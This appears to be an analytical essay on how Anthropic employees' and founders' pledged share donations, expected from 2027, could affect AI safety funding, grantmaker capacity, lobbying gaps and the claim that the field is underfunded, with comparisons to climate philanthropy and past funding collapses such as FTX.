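Employees have already promised their pledged shares to charity, and Anthropic has reserved its match, so how well funded AI safety looks in 2027 will have little effect on the size of those pledges. It could have a large effect on where they go, because an employee choosing between AI safety and global health has good reason to ask which needs the money more. In the earlier formula, *u* is then the value of a malaria or animal welfare grant rather than of personal spending, so the gain may be small.

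There is better evidence that influence ran the other way, and that the expected donations affected Coefficient Giving's own budget. Its July 2026 announcement that it was raising its commitment to GiveWell to $1bn referred to "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Later that month, Berger said Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to these trends. He added that "there is a great deal of room for other organizations and approaches". So the prospect of other people's donations has helped to make the largest funder less restrained, before most of those people could legally give away any shares.

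Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder, and he expects midsize donors to play a disproportionately large role. He has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees. People who run AI safety groups are presumably talking to Anthropic employees too, and probably to many more of them. When those employees can give, in the spring of 2027, they will judge the funding gaps that remain then.

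## How much of the expected money can reach AI safety work?

Suppose an early employee of Anthropic pledges $1m of shares and the company adds $3m. When the lock-up ends in 2027, the employee can move the $4m into a donor-advised fund. Before any of it reaches a safety researcher, the employee has to choose AI safety over other causes, someone has to find a group worth funding, and the group has to be willing to take money from an AI company's shares. If the employee wants a fifth to go to AI safety and the fund pays out a tenth of its money each year, safety groups get $80,000 in the first year.

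Both fractions are guesses. The slow payout reduces the first year's sum more than the choice of cause does, but it only delays the money, while money given to other causes, such as malaria nets, never reaches AI safety.

### What the donors want to fund

There seems to be no public survey of which causes Anthropic's shareholders favour. The most specific guess is in *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a forum post written before the listing. Its author expected the founders to spend 17 per cent of their whole stake on good AI safety work, and employees to give away 14 per cent of theirs effectively. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares, and the author thought employees had pledged 65 per cent, so each guess is just over a fifth of the shares that group pledged. After adding investors, the author put the total at about 7 per cent of the company.

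That total is probably too high. It assumes that employees have pledged nearly 16 per cent of Anthropic, but the shares reserved in the company's filing suggest that their pledges and the match together come to a little under 5 per cent. The guess of a fifth doesn't depend on this, though the author warned readers not to defer to any of the numbers.

The donors' statements and actions give few firm clues. Dario Amodei has long been interested in global health. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) describes a 2010 blog post in which Amodei weighed giving $10,000 to a tuberculosis group or a vaccination group. Fortune (2026) presented the founders' pledge as a response to the inequality that AI might cause and did not connect it with AI safety. Anthropic has not mentioned outside safety research among the possible uses of its Public Benefit Fund.

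Employees are thinking about where to give. Shultz, who is hostile to the whole enterprise, cites the writer Jasmine Sun, who spoke to dozens of them and found that their charitable accounts were the most common topic when they discussed the listing. Some reportedly lean towards groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. Even those donations may not go to AI safety, because effective altruists also fund malaria nets and campaigns for farmed animals.

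*Grantmaking for AI safety*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, estimates that "hundreds of people" at Anthropic and OpenAI are concerned about AI safety. Anthropic alone has 5,300 employees, but people who joined early because of safety probably hold far more stock than the average employee, so their share of the money could be much larger than their share of the staff.

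Other charities are competing for these donors. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, told Pollard that it had spent months working out what would stop it from growing quickly, and had secured investment to supply recipients with more mobile phones. Woo, in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, thinks animal causes may receive a windfall. Advisers may also direct donors to other causes. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient Giving had raised more than $300m from outside donors for global health and wellbeing in the last few years.

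### A range for yearly giving

Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, assumed that AI donors would want to spend about 10 per cent of their charitable assets each year. She called this conservative, since foundations pay out 5 to 9 per cent on average and donor-advised funds 20 to 25 per cent. She applied the rate to $370bn, more than half of it held by the OpenAI Foundation, and estimated $37bn a year for all causes. If the AI companies doubled in value and donors spent 15 per cent, the figure would be about $100bn.

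The table below applies her 10 per cent to the Anthropic pledges, valued at $87.64 a share. The percentages for AI safety are assumptions. The middle case for employees and founders uses the forum author's guess of a fifth. The Public Benefit Fund gets lower percentages because Anthropic has emphasised other uses for it.

| Source | Value | Paid out yearly at 10% | AI safety, low | AI safety, middle | AI safety, high |
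|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pledges and match | $70bn | $7.0bn | $0.35bn (5%) | $1.40bn (20%) | $2.80bn (40%) |
| Founders' pledges | $118bn | $11.8bn | $0.59bn (5%) | $2.36bn (20%) | $4.72bn (40%) |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74bn | $7.4bn | $0 (0%) | $0.37bn (5%) | $0.74bn (10%) |
| **Total** | **$262bn** | **$26.2bn** | **$0.94bn** | **$4.13bn** | **$8.26bn** |

The forum author estimated that AI safety nonprofits would receive about $1.6bn in 2026, and Manifund's figures add up to nearly $1.9bn. The low case would therefore add roughly half of what the field gets now, the middle case more than twice as much, and the high case at least four times as much. None of this extra money could arrive before 2028, the first full year in which both employees and founders can give freely.

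More than half of the money in the middle case comes from the founders, who can change their minds. Without their money, the total falls to about $1.8bn a year, which would still roughly double the field's income. The table leaves out the OpenAI Foundation. If it paid out a tenth of a $190bn stake each year and a twentieth of that payout went to AI safety, it would add almost $1bn a year.

The payout rate is at least as uncertain as the choice of cause. At the OpenAI Foundation's estimated 2026 rate of 0.13 per cent, the Anthropic pledges would pay out $340m a year for all causes, and about $54m for AI safety in the middle case. David Callahan, editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all early on, partly because they're busy.

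Some donors may also delay giving on purpose. The forum author thinks donors who invest very aggressively could multiply their share of the world's wealth by 400 before superintelligence arrives, though they call that figure "unstable". Commenters objected that borrowing to invest risks losing everything and the best funds can't absorb such large sums. A donor who believed even a small part of the claim would have a reason to keep most of their money invested, although the author also thinks the field should already be spending more.

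### Who would choose the grants

Perhaps 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker made this low-confidence estimate in about 20 minutes in March 2026. If these people direct $1.6bn in 2026, each will direct $27m to $53m on average. At the same rate, the middle case would require about 80 to 155 more grantmakers.

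Funders have not hired that fast. By the same person's count, Coefficient Giving's programme staff for catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 in the three years to the end of 2025. If the whole field grew at that pace, it would take four to six years to have enough grantmakers for the middle case.

The best evidence that staff are the main limit comes from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Mendel (2025) reported that the team made $40m of grants in 2024 and would make over $140m in 2025. (Berger's figure of roughly $50m for 2024 may include technical work that other teams funded.) The team's headcount tripled over the same period, and Mendel wrote that its members thought the distribution of impact per dollar had "stayed about the same".

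By Mendel's account, impact per dollar didn't fall after the new staff joined. It should have fallen if the team had already been funding every good project in 2024, because the new staff would have had to support worse ones. Good projects were therefore probably going without money because nobody had time to find or assess them. An earlier recruitment post, *New roles on my team*, written when Open Philanthropy was recommending around $25m a year for technical safety, predicted that new hires would quickly lead to "more and better grants".

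Grantmakers can also create projects that wouldn't otherwise exist. Jason Gross, a researcher, asked Mendel for $10,000 for computing power. After several conversations, Mendel gave him and a colleague, Rajashree Agrawal, $1m to try something more ambitious. They founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct, and told Mendel they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

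How quickly funders act also matters. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major AI company and started an organisation with seed money from Coefficient Giving. Both had other job offers, and she thought a slower funder would probably have lost them.

### Reasons to doubt the staff shortage

Mendel was recruiting, so he had a reason to stress how much difference another grantmaker would make. The people who judged that impact had held steady had also chosen the grants, many of which were too new to have produced results. One commenter thought most of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers lacked a deep understanding of the hardest parts of alignment. If so, the team could have kept to the same standard while missing the most valuable work throughout.

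The supply of good projects was also growing. Berger thought that better AI models had made safety research more productive, and training programmes were sending more people into the field. The team might have found many more projects to fund in 2025 even if good ones had been scarce the year before. Comparing the two years therefore can't separate the effect of new staff from that of new opportunities. The evidence would be stronger if another funder had tripled its staff and found more to fund in a year when the field wasn't growing.

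The shortage is partly due to Coefficient Giving's own hiring standards, which Mendel acknowledged it could lower, adding that it might be striking the wrong balance. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) that a new hire on its AI teams would probably move over $30m in the first year, and perhaps over $100m. If that's right, even a somewhat weaker candidate could be worth hiring. He also reported that the organisation had extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

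The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, raised a harder objection in a comment on that post. He thought he could immediately name five organisations that could each make good use of another $10m, and suggested Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The fund moves millions of dollars with part-time evaluators who work for a month or two, and he asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if this does any good.

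Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good group might still lack money. Some were waiting in a queue, and others had found new uses for money since their last grant but his staff had no time to check them. Both problems came from a shortage of staff. Hiring more grantmakers at Coefficient Giving would not help groups that wanted money from other funders, or groups that could have used more only for work below Coefficient Giving's funding bar.

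He added that most of his new hires' time would go into planning and finding founders for organisations that don't exist yet, which takes far longer per dollar than answering applications. So the number of grantmakers the field needs depends heavily on what work they do. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution alone was larger than what its technical team had expected to give in all of 2025. A few more grants of that size could distribute a lot of money without many new staff.

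Computing power could absorb even more. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* tentatively proposes spending most of the field's money on it, potentially tens of billions of dollars, so that AI systems could do safety research during a period of very rapid progress. Nobody yet knows whether philanthropists will be able to buy enough computing power then, or use it well.

Even with plenty of grantmakers, there could still be too few founders. Muehlhauser acknowledged this in a footnote to the post, though he thought staff could find more founders if they had more time to search. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* calls for people to start research projects and lobbying groups as well as new grant programmes. Ransohoff thinks philanthropy as a whole has orders of magnitude fewer great organisations than it would need. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches funders with scientific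 projects, told Pollard that spending philanthropic money well is "not an automatic step".

### Groups that turn the money down

Some AI safety groups evaluate the companies whose shares made these donors rich. METR, which tests how capable and dangerous AI models are, has a policy of refusing money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. The policy would allow gifts from ordinary employees, but METR told Transformer that in practice it had mostly been stricter and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality.

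The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, accepts no money from leading AI companies or their employees. Epoch AI takes money from large AI companies. Transformer found in March 2026 that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from these companies' employees.

The difference between these rules could matter a great deal to Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities, recommends that major AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who now works there and led the policy's latest revision, has noted that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the sort of nonprofit that might do these reviews. It is unclear whether depending on employees' donations would count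 as a financial interest.

Refusing donations needn't reduce the field's total funding much. If METR turns down $1m from an AI company employee, the employee can fund a university lab instead, and a donor with no AI shares can fund METR. But few of the field's largest funders fit that description, since Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna were all early investors in Anthropic.

Intermediaries face the same problem. Transformer expected the Astralis Foundation to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving, but Astralis would first have to drop its rule against such gifts.

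### Will these donors avoid the industry's critics?

Many people in the field expect donors from the AI industry to avoid funding groups that oppose it. One forum user quoted by Transformer predicted that these donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer wrote that MIRI and PauseAI, which want AI development stopped or paused, were unlikely to get much of the money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests.

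The financial incentive applies even to donors who plan to give nearly everything away. A law that cut Anthropic's share price by 10 per cent would reduce the value of the unsold pledges by about $26bn, so a donor could oppose it to protect the charities' funding. Selling the pledged shares quickly would remove that reason, but the donor would still have a financial interest in any shares they kept.

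Anthropic's employees would probably give little to campaigns for a pause even if they owned no shares, because people who think nobody should be building advanced AI don't usually take jobs there. In the comments on the forum post, one reader predicted that most Anthropic money would go to "inoffensive safety research" that companies already do. Another replied that Anthropic's leaders seem to think slightly slower progress would be good for society, and quoted the company's statement that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. The first reader answered that the leaders were still much too optimistic about solving alignment without a pause, and would spend their money accordingly.

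However, employees don't need the company's approval to make personal gifts, and they sometimes disagree with their bosses. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI employees' political gifts aligned with the side Anthropic supports. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic employees used their money to improve their own industry, which they understand better than almost anyone. But he doubted that they could resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry was held accountable.

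Moskovitz and Tallinn, both early investors in Anthropic, have supported MIRI, which wants the company's work halted. This is fairly strong evidence that an Anthropic stake doesn't by itself stop someone from funding such critics. It is weaker evidence about employees, who would be paying people to campaign against their own colleagues.

### Lobbying and political giving

Most of the pledged money can't go to political work. Donor-advised funds can't pay for election campaigns and can support very little lobbying, and Anthropic has ruled out both for shares in its Public Benefit Fund. The match also favours charities, because $1m of shares can become $4m for a research nonprofit but stays $1m for a 501(c)(4) group that lobbies for AI laws.

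The company itself has given much more to political advocacy. It paid Public First Action $20m in February 2026 and another $20m in July, which together is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in all of 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) compares the first payment with the $125m that Leading the Future, a political group that wants lighter regulation, planned to spend that year.

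Anthropic (2026) says that both payments are for public education and policy, and that Public First Action may not use them to influence elections. The group also backs candidates, and a restricted gift may free other donors' money for campaigns.

It is debatable whether this $40m counts as AI safety funding. Anthropic wants compulsory testing and independent evaluation of models that pose catastrophic risks, and wants governments to be able to slow or block their release. Safety groups with no connection to the company want much the same. Anthropic also supports tighter export controls on chips. It defends these on national security grounds, but they would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Advocates for a pause would have spent the money quite differently.

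Employees had given far less by March 2026, when Transformer counted $401,250 in donations from them to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. Federal law limits what one person can give to a candidate for Congress, so we can infer little from this total about how much they would spend on politics if they could give more. Employees who want to fund lobbying after the lock-up ends can use shares they haven't pledged to charity.

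## Does the expected money make the claim of underfunding moot?

The answer depends on what "underfunded" means. People who call AI safety underfunded may mean that it received too little in past years, that another dollar would do more good there than elsewhere, that certain kinds of work lack money, or that total spending is small for the size of the risk. Donations in 2028 can't change what the field was able to do in 2024. But they could make AI safety a worse use of the next dollar than malaria nets, and they could leave lobbying groups short of money even if research groups have plenty.

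Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, pointed in its October 2025 appeal to the size of climate philanthropy, to gaps that Good Ventures would not fill, and to its own estimate that it could offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. These arguments support different claims, and the expected money affects them differently.

### Too little in past years

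The claim of underfunding is strongest for 2024. Coefficient Giving gave $46m for technical safety research that year and $157m in 2025. If impact per dollar held steady, as its technical team believed, Coefficient Giving could have made up to $111m more in worthwhile grants in 2024. The true figure is probably lower, because better AI models created some of the opportunities that the team funded in 2025.

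Later donors can make up part of the loss. They can still fund a postponed experiment, which better models might make cheaper. But a researcher who took another job in 2024 spent a year or more on other work, and donors can't make up for that time if AI becomes dangerous before the new money has had time to help.

The case is weaker for earlier years. Berger writes in his letter that a lack of talent and "strategic clarity" held the organisation back at first, so doubling its budget in 2016 might have achieved little. But the extra money might also have helped train more people sooner, as the first small grant to MATS eventually did.

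The expected money makes low past spending look worse in one respect. An organisation founded in 2020 would have had eight years to grow before the main donations arrive, and a field about to receive billions needs large, experienced organisations more than a field whose budget will stay flat does. But Anthropic did not exist in 2020, so Open Philanthropy could hardly have planned for its employees' donations.

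### The climate comparison

Open Philanthropy estimated that climate philanthropy totaled roughly $9bn to $15bn in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2024* (2025) gives a similar range for climate gifts from foundations and individuals worldwide, $9.3bn to $15.8bn.

The AI safety figure is harder to reproduce. Dividing Open Philanthropy's range by 20 gives $450m to $750m. Its own commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding came to $168m in 2024, and the four other funders with usable figures together gave at most about $84m. Open Philanthropy presumably counted more donors or a wider range of work, but it did not publish the calculation. If AI safety funding was only the $250m or so in these figures, climate philanthropy would have been 37 to 63 times as large.

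Both fields have grown since. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates climate giving at $11.7bn to $18.4bn in 2024, with signs that it held steady or grew in 2025. Manifund's figures for AI safety add up to $566m for 2025 and about $1.85bn for 2026.

| AI safety giving | Climate giving | Climate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: about $250m | 2023: $9.3–15.8bn | 37 to 63 |
| 2025: $566m | 2024: $11.7–18.4bn | 21 to 33 |
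| 2026, expected: about $1.85bn | 2024: $11.7–18.4bn | 6 to 10 |
| 2028 or later, middle case: about $6bn | 2024: $11.7–18.4bn | 2 to 3 |

The last row adds the earlier middle case for the Anthropic pledges, about $4.1bn a year, to what the field expects in 2026. Even without that money, the ratio of 20 was two to three times too high by the end of 2026, though it would be about right for 2025 if Manifund's list is complete.

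It also compares different kinds of giving. Foundations supplied only $6bn of the 2024 climate total, as Helen Mountford of ClimateWorks told the Packard Foundation, and individuals gave the rest. Lists of AI safety funders include some individuals' money, such as gifts through Longview, but miss many private donations. ClimateWorks' *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* reports that foundation giving rose 30 per cent to reach $6bn in 2024, which implies about $4.6bn in 2023. If Open Philanthropy had used that 2023 figure, its ratio would have been between 6 and 10.

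Even a better ratio wouldn't show how much money AI safety needs. Climate philanthropy may be too small, as ClimateWorks believes, or it may be the wrong model for a field that needs researchers more than equipment. The comparison is useful mainly to people who already think the two risks are similar in size. Others could think $6bn a year far too little or $250m too much, depending on whether they expect AI to threaten human extinction or doubt the danger.

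The expected money may satisfy some people who say that total spending is too small for the risk, but it can't settle whether AI safety is underfunded. Spending could be far too small for the risk even if an extra dollar would achieve very little that year, because there may not be enough researchers or grantmakers to use it well.

### What the two-to-five-times figure measures

Open Philanthropy's other figure compares one AI safety grant with another, so it can't show that AI safety needs money more than global health does. The figure could be true even in a very well-funded field, if the rich donors all avoided the same groups.

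It's better evidence that certain kinds of work lack money, though the implicit matches that Open Philanthropy described may account for much of it. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal grant does 1 unit of good per dollar, and a group that wants at most half its money from Good Ventures does v units. An outside dollar to the group does v units directly. It also lets Good Ventures move a dollar to the group from its marginal grant, which adds v − 1. The total is

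v + (v − 1) = 2v − 1.

A group that is 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant therefore makes the outside dollar look twice as good, and a group three times as good makes it look five times as good. Open Philanthropy didn't explain how it arrived at its range, so it may have used a different calculation. But the top of the range doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was neglecting projects five times as good as the ones Good Ventures funded.

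The figure also describes what an adviser could find for the next donor, and the best options run out as more donors arrive. A few million dollars might go to a conservative policy group that badly needs the money, but there are too few such groups to absorb the next billion.

Coefficient Giving didn't repeat or update the estimate when it announced its AI expansion in September 2026. The ratio could have risen, because tripling its AI budget may have pushed Good Ventures into less valuable grants. It could also have fallen, because Good Ventures has reopened some areas it left in 2024 and outside donors have filled some of the gaps.

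### Plenty for research, little for lobbying

Several research and training groups now have more money than they could have expected two years ago. Coefficient Giving reports grants of more than $70m to Redwood Research over two years and $68m to Epoch AI over three, more than double what it gave Epoch in the previous four years. It also approved $10m for an institute led by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, 12 days after first speaking to him. The institute will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. BlueDot Impact has raised $71m in total.

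An adviser to AI safety donors argued in 2026 that the field's lobbying groups had fallen far behind in funding. By the adviser's account, the AI industry spent over $100m lobbying the US federal government in 2025, while the largest 501(c)(4) group working on AI safety spent $310,000. The adviser found only one notable Coefficient Giving grant to such a group, $3m to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024.

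The adviser also worked out what the tax deduction is worth. A donor with an income of $5m who gives $1m to a research charity can't deduct the first $25,000, under a rule that took effect in 2026. Deducting the rest saves 35 per cent of it, or $341,250, so the gift costs $658,750 after tax. The donor could instead give that $658,750 to a lobbying group, without a deduction, which is the better choice if a lobbying dollar does more than about 1.5 times as much good as a research dollar.

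For Anthropic employees who get the three-to-one match, a dollar given to lobbying has to do about six times as much good as a dollar given to work that qualifies for the match. The expected money could therefore widen the funding gap between the two kinds of work.

The comparison with industry overstates the gap. Companies lobby on many subjects besides catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's payments to Public First Action in 2026 were more than 100 times the $310,000 the adviser cited, although that group does more than lobby. Those payments also show how quickly one donor can change the funding of such a small field.

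A reader objected that legal form is a poor guide to which groups are short of money. Palisade and PauseAI US are 501(c)(3) charities that campaign on AI risk, and in the reader's view they were as short of money as the lobbyists, because few large funders like that kind of work. If donors from AI companies dislike campaigns against their industry, as many people in the field expect, these charities could stay short of money no matter how much AI safety as a whole receives.

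### Would the next dollar still do more good here?

Of the four claims, the expected money is most likely to overturn this one. Karnofsky guessed in 2016 that ten times the money would do only about twice the good, and AI safety giving could grow roughly tenfold, from $566m in 2025 to about $6bn in the middle case. If his guess held and giving grew that much, the last dollar would do about a fifth as much good as it did in 2025. Someone who thought in 2025 that AI safety was three times as good a cause as global health should then switch to global health, but someone who thought it was ten times as good should not.

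But the last dollar spent on global health is also doing less good. Coefficient Giving announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it was halving its funding bar for global health and wellbeing. It will now pay about $100 to save a year of healthy life, up from about $50. GiveWell had already lowered its own bar by a quarter. If global health spending does half as much good as before, AI safety spending has to start only 2.5 times as good, instead of five times, to stay ahead.

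Karnofsky's guess may also be out of date, because AI safety can use more money than it could in 2016. There are more trained researchers, AI models do some of the work, and Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets and higher salaries. But funders in a hurry can pay more for the same work.

The money could also arrive slowly. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist, notes that rich people in earlier waves gave away about 1 to 1.5 per cent a year, far below the 10 per cent that Ransohoff assumed. At 1.5 per cent, the middle case would add about $620m a year to AI safety, a third of what the field expects in 2026. That wouldn't change the value of the next dollar much.

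### Kaufman's argument for giving now

Jeff Kaufman argued in December 2025 that the prospect of much more money for AI safety is a reason to give to it now. Kaufman works on detecting new pathogens and usually gives away half his income, and at the time he was considering giving from his savings as well.

In his example, other donors will give a charity $1m this year and $10m next year, and he has $200,000 to give. If he gives it all now, the charity gets $1.2m this year and $10m next year. If he splits it evenly, the charity gets $1.1m and then $10.1m. The second $100,000 would raise this year's budget by 9 per cent but next year's by only 1 per cent. Giving it this year would also help the charity hire and plan in time to use the $10m well.

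How much better it is to give now depends on what might go wrong. Suppose each 1 per cent added to a year's budget does the same amount of good, so a dollar does half as much good when the budget is twice as large. Next year's dollar then compares with this year's as follows.

| What other donors give next year | Value of a dollar next year, if a dollar this year is worth 1 |
|---|---|
| $10m for certain | 0.10 |
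| $10m or $1m, equally likely | 0.55 |
| $10m or $0.5m, equally likely | 1.05 |

Even if there is a 50% chance that the new money never comes, a dollar this year is still worth almost twice as much as a dollar next year. The argument fails only if funding might fall below its present level, because a dollar saved for a bad year would then be very valuable.

Anthropic's listing has removed some of the doubts about Kaufman's prediction. He cited a forecast that the company would probably list around June 2027 and used a valuation of $300bn. One reader thought there was a 50 per cent chance that it would never list. It listed in November 2026 at five times the valuation Kaufman had used. The remaining doubt is about the donors, who could give slowly, lose interest or prefer other causes.

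Another reader objected, on more theoretical grounds, that if large funders can see the money coming, they should already be moving their own spending forward until a dollar is worth about the same in every year. That has partly happened. The middle case is a rise of more than tenfold over AI safety's 2025 budget, close to Kaufman's example, but only about 3.2-fold over the 2026 budget, which reflects Coefficient Giving's expansion. By the rule used in the table, a dollar given in 2026 is still worth about three times as much as one given after the money arrives, but the advantage is much smaller than a year earlier.

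The argument also doesn't apply equally to all AI safety work. A group that wants to pause AI development may get little from Anthropic's shareholders, so its budget may be as small in 2028 as it is now. For a donor to that group, the danger from AI is the only special reason to give soon.

### When expected money did not come

Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes future funding for global health as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of some very volatile assets, the share of that value that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that philanthropy that goes to global health. The same description fits AI safety equally well. If each number turns out to be half what people expect, the cause gets an eighth of the expected money.

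The FTX Future Fund's assets disappeared. When the fund launched in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100m and perhaps $1bn in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160m (Fortune, 2022). In November FTX collapsed and the fund's whole team resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised (Fortune, 2022). The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* found that some grantees had received nothing, while others feared having to repay money they already had.

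The collapse may have left AI safety worse off than if the fund had never existed. One person in the field recalled that people had left well-paid jobs to start safety groups, and that funding then fell back to its old level with many more people competing for it. This person guessed that hundreds might have left jobs this way, though nobody seems to have counted. The result is like the bottom row of the table above, because each organisation could count on less money than before.

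Anthropic's shares are a safer basis for planning. They trade publicly, and a charity that sells donated shares should normally be able to keep the proceeds, whereas FTX's grants came from a company that had misused its customers' deposits. The main risk is a fall in the share price. The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", which could leave safety groups short of money after a crash. Their work might be less urgent if the crash came because AI progress had stalled, but the danger would be as great as before if Anthropic had lost customers to a rival.

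The Navigation Fund shows how a cause can miss out on promised money even when the donor stays rich. Jed McCaleb's foundation started in November 2023 and advertised for someone to lead the distribution of $20m a year for AI safety, but that money apparently never came. The forum profile *The Navigation Fund* later described the $20m as a target for grants across several causes. The foundation's total giving then grew from $4m in its first year to over $60m by 2025, but most of it went to causes other than AI safety.

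### How the newcomers changed Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving is already acting on much the same reasoning as Kaufman. On 23 July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175m to $1bn, mainly because it expected more money later from both Good Ventures and other funders. It wanted to fill the best funding gaps while they were still open and help charities grow before the other donors arrived. Its secondary reasons were rapid progress in AI and Good Ventures' long-standing wish to spend faster.

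As a result, GiveWell expected to commit at least $1bn in grants in 2026, up from $418m in 2025. Coefficient Giving called the increase a one-off surge and hoped that other funders would "pick up the baton", but warned that the expected money might well not come.

Berger was talking about philanthropy as a whole when he said he did not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Asterisk, which hosted the event where he spoke and receives funding from Coefficient Giving, dates the event to 9 July, two weeks before the GiveWell announcement, although Pollard puts it in late July. The moderator had asked how far new donors would engage with existing philanthropy. Berger expected them to defer to organisations like his "well under 50 percent" of the time, partly because the OpenAI Foundation held about half the money. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving accounted for more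 than half of what the funders listed by Manifund expected to give in 2026, so his remark doesn't describe its position there.

Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending responded to the expected money, but apparently less directly. In September, it said it was expanding first because forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive had shortened, and second because a wave of new donors might be coming. It argued that money received now was "worth more than resources arriving in two years". Kaufman makes the same argument, and Coefficient Giving has backed it with over $1bn of commitments.

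The timing makes it hard to say how much the newcomers mattered. In March 2026, Berger already expected a surge of new philanthropy but was still unsure that AI giving would rise much that year. By September, the expected donations had become larger and more likely, but Coefficient Giving had also simplified its approval process, shortened its investigations and become more worried about AI. Good Ventures also had more to spend. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported in December 2025 that the foundation's available assets had grown by about half since the end of 2023, and that it wanted to give faster.

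Coefficient Giving described the GiveWell increase as temporary, but it aims to keep increasing its AI giving for as long as it finds good opportunities. It did not announce a lower bar for AI safety grants, and it expected to keep turning down many good proposals so that it could concentrate on its most important bets. It could raise its GiveWell commitment by $825m with little extra work because GiveWell would choose the grants, whereas its own staff still had to find most of the AI safety projects.

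The surge could also discourage some new donors. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that lower returns at GiveWell might lead other funders to give elsewhere, and thought this would be partly rational. An Anthropic employee choosing a safety group in 2027 may likewise hesitate to fund Redwood or Epoch, which already have large grants covering the next few years. That employee will probably need to find a younger group, or one that Coefficient Giving has turned down, to make as much difference as an earlier donor could have.
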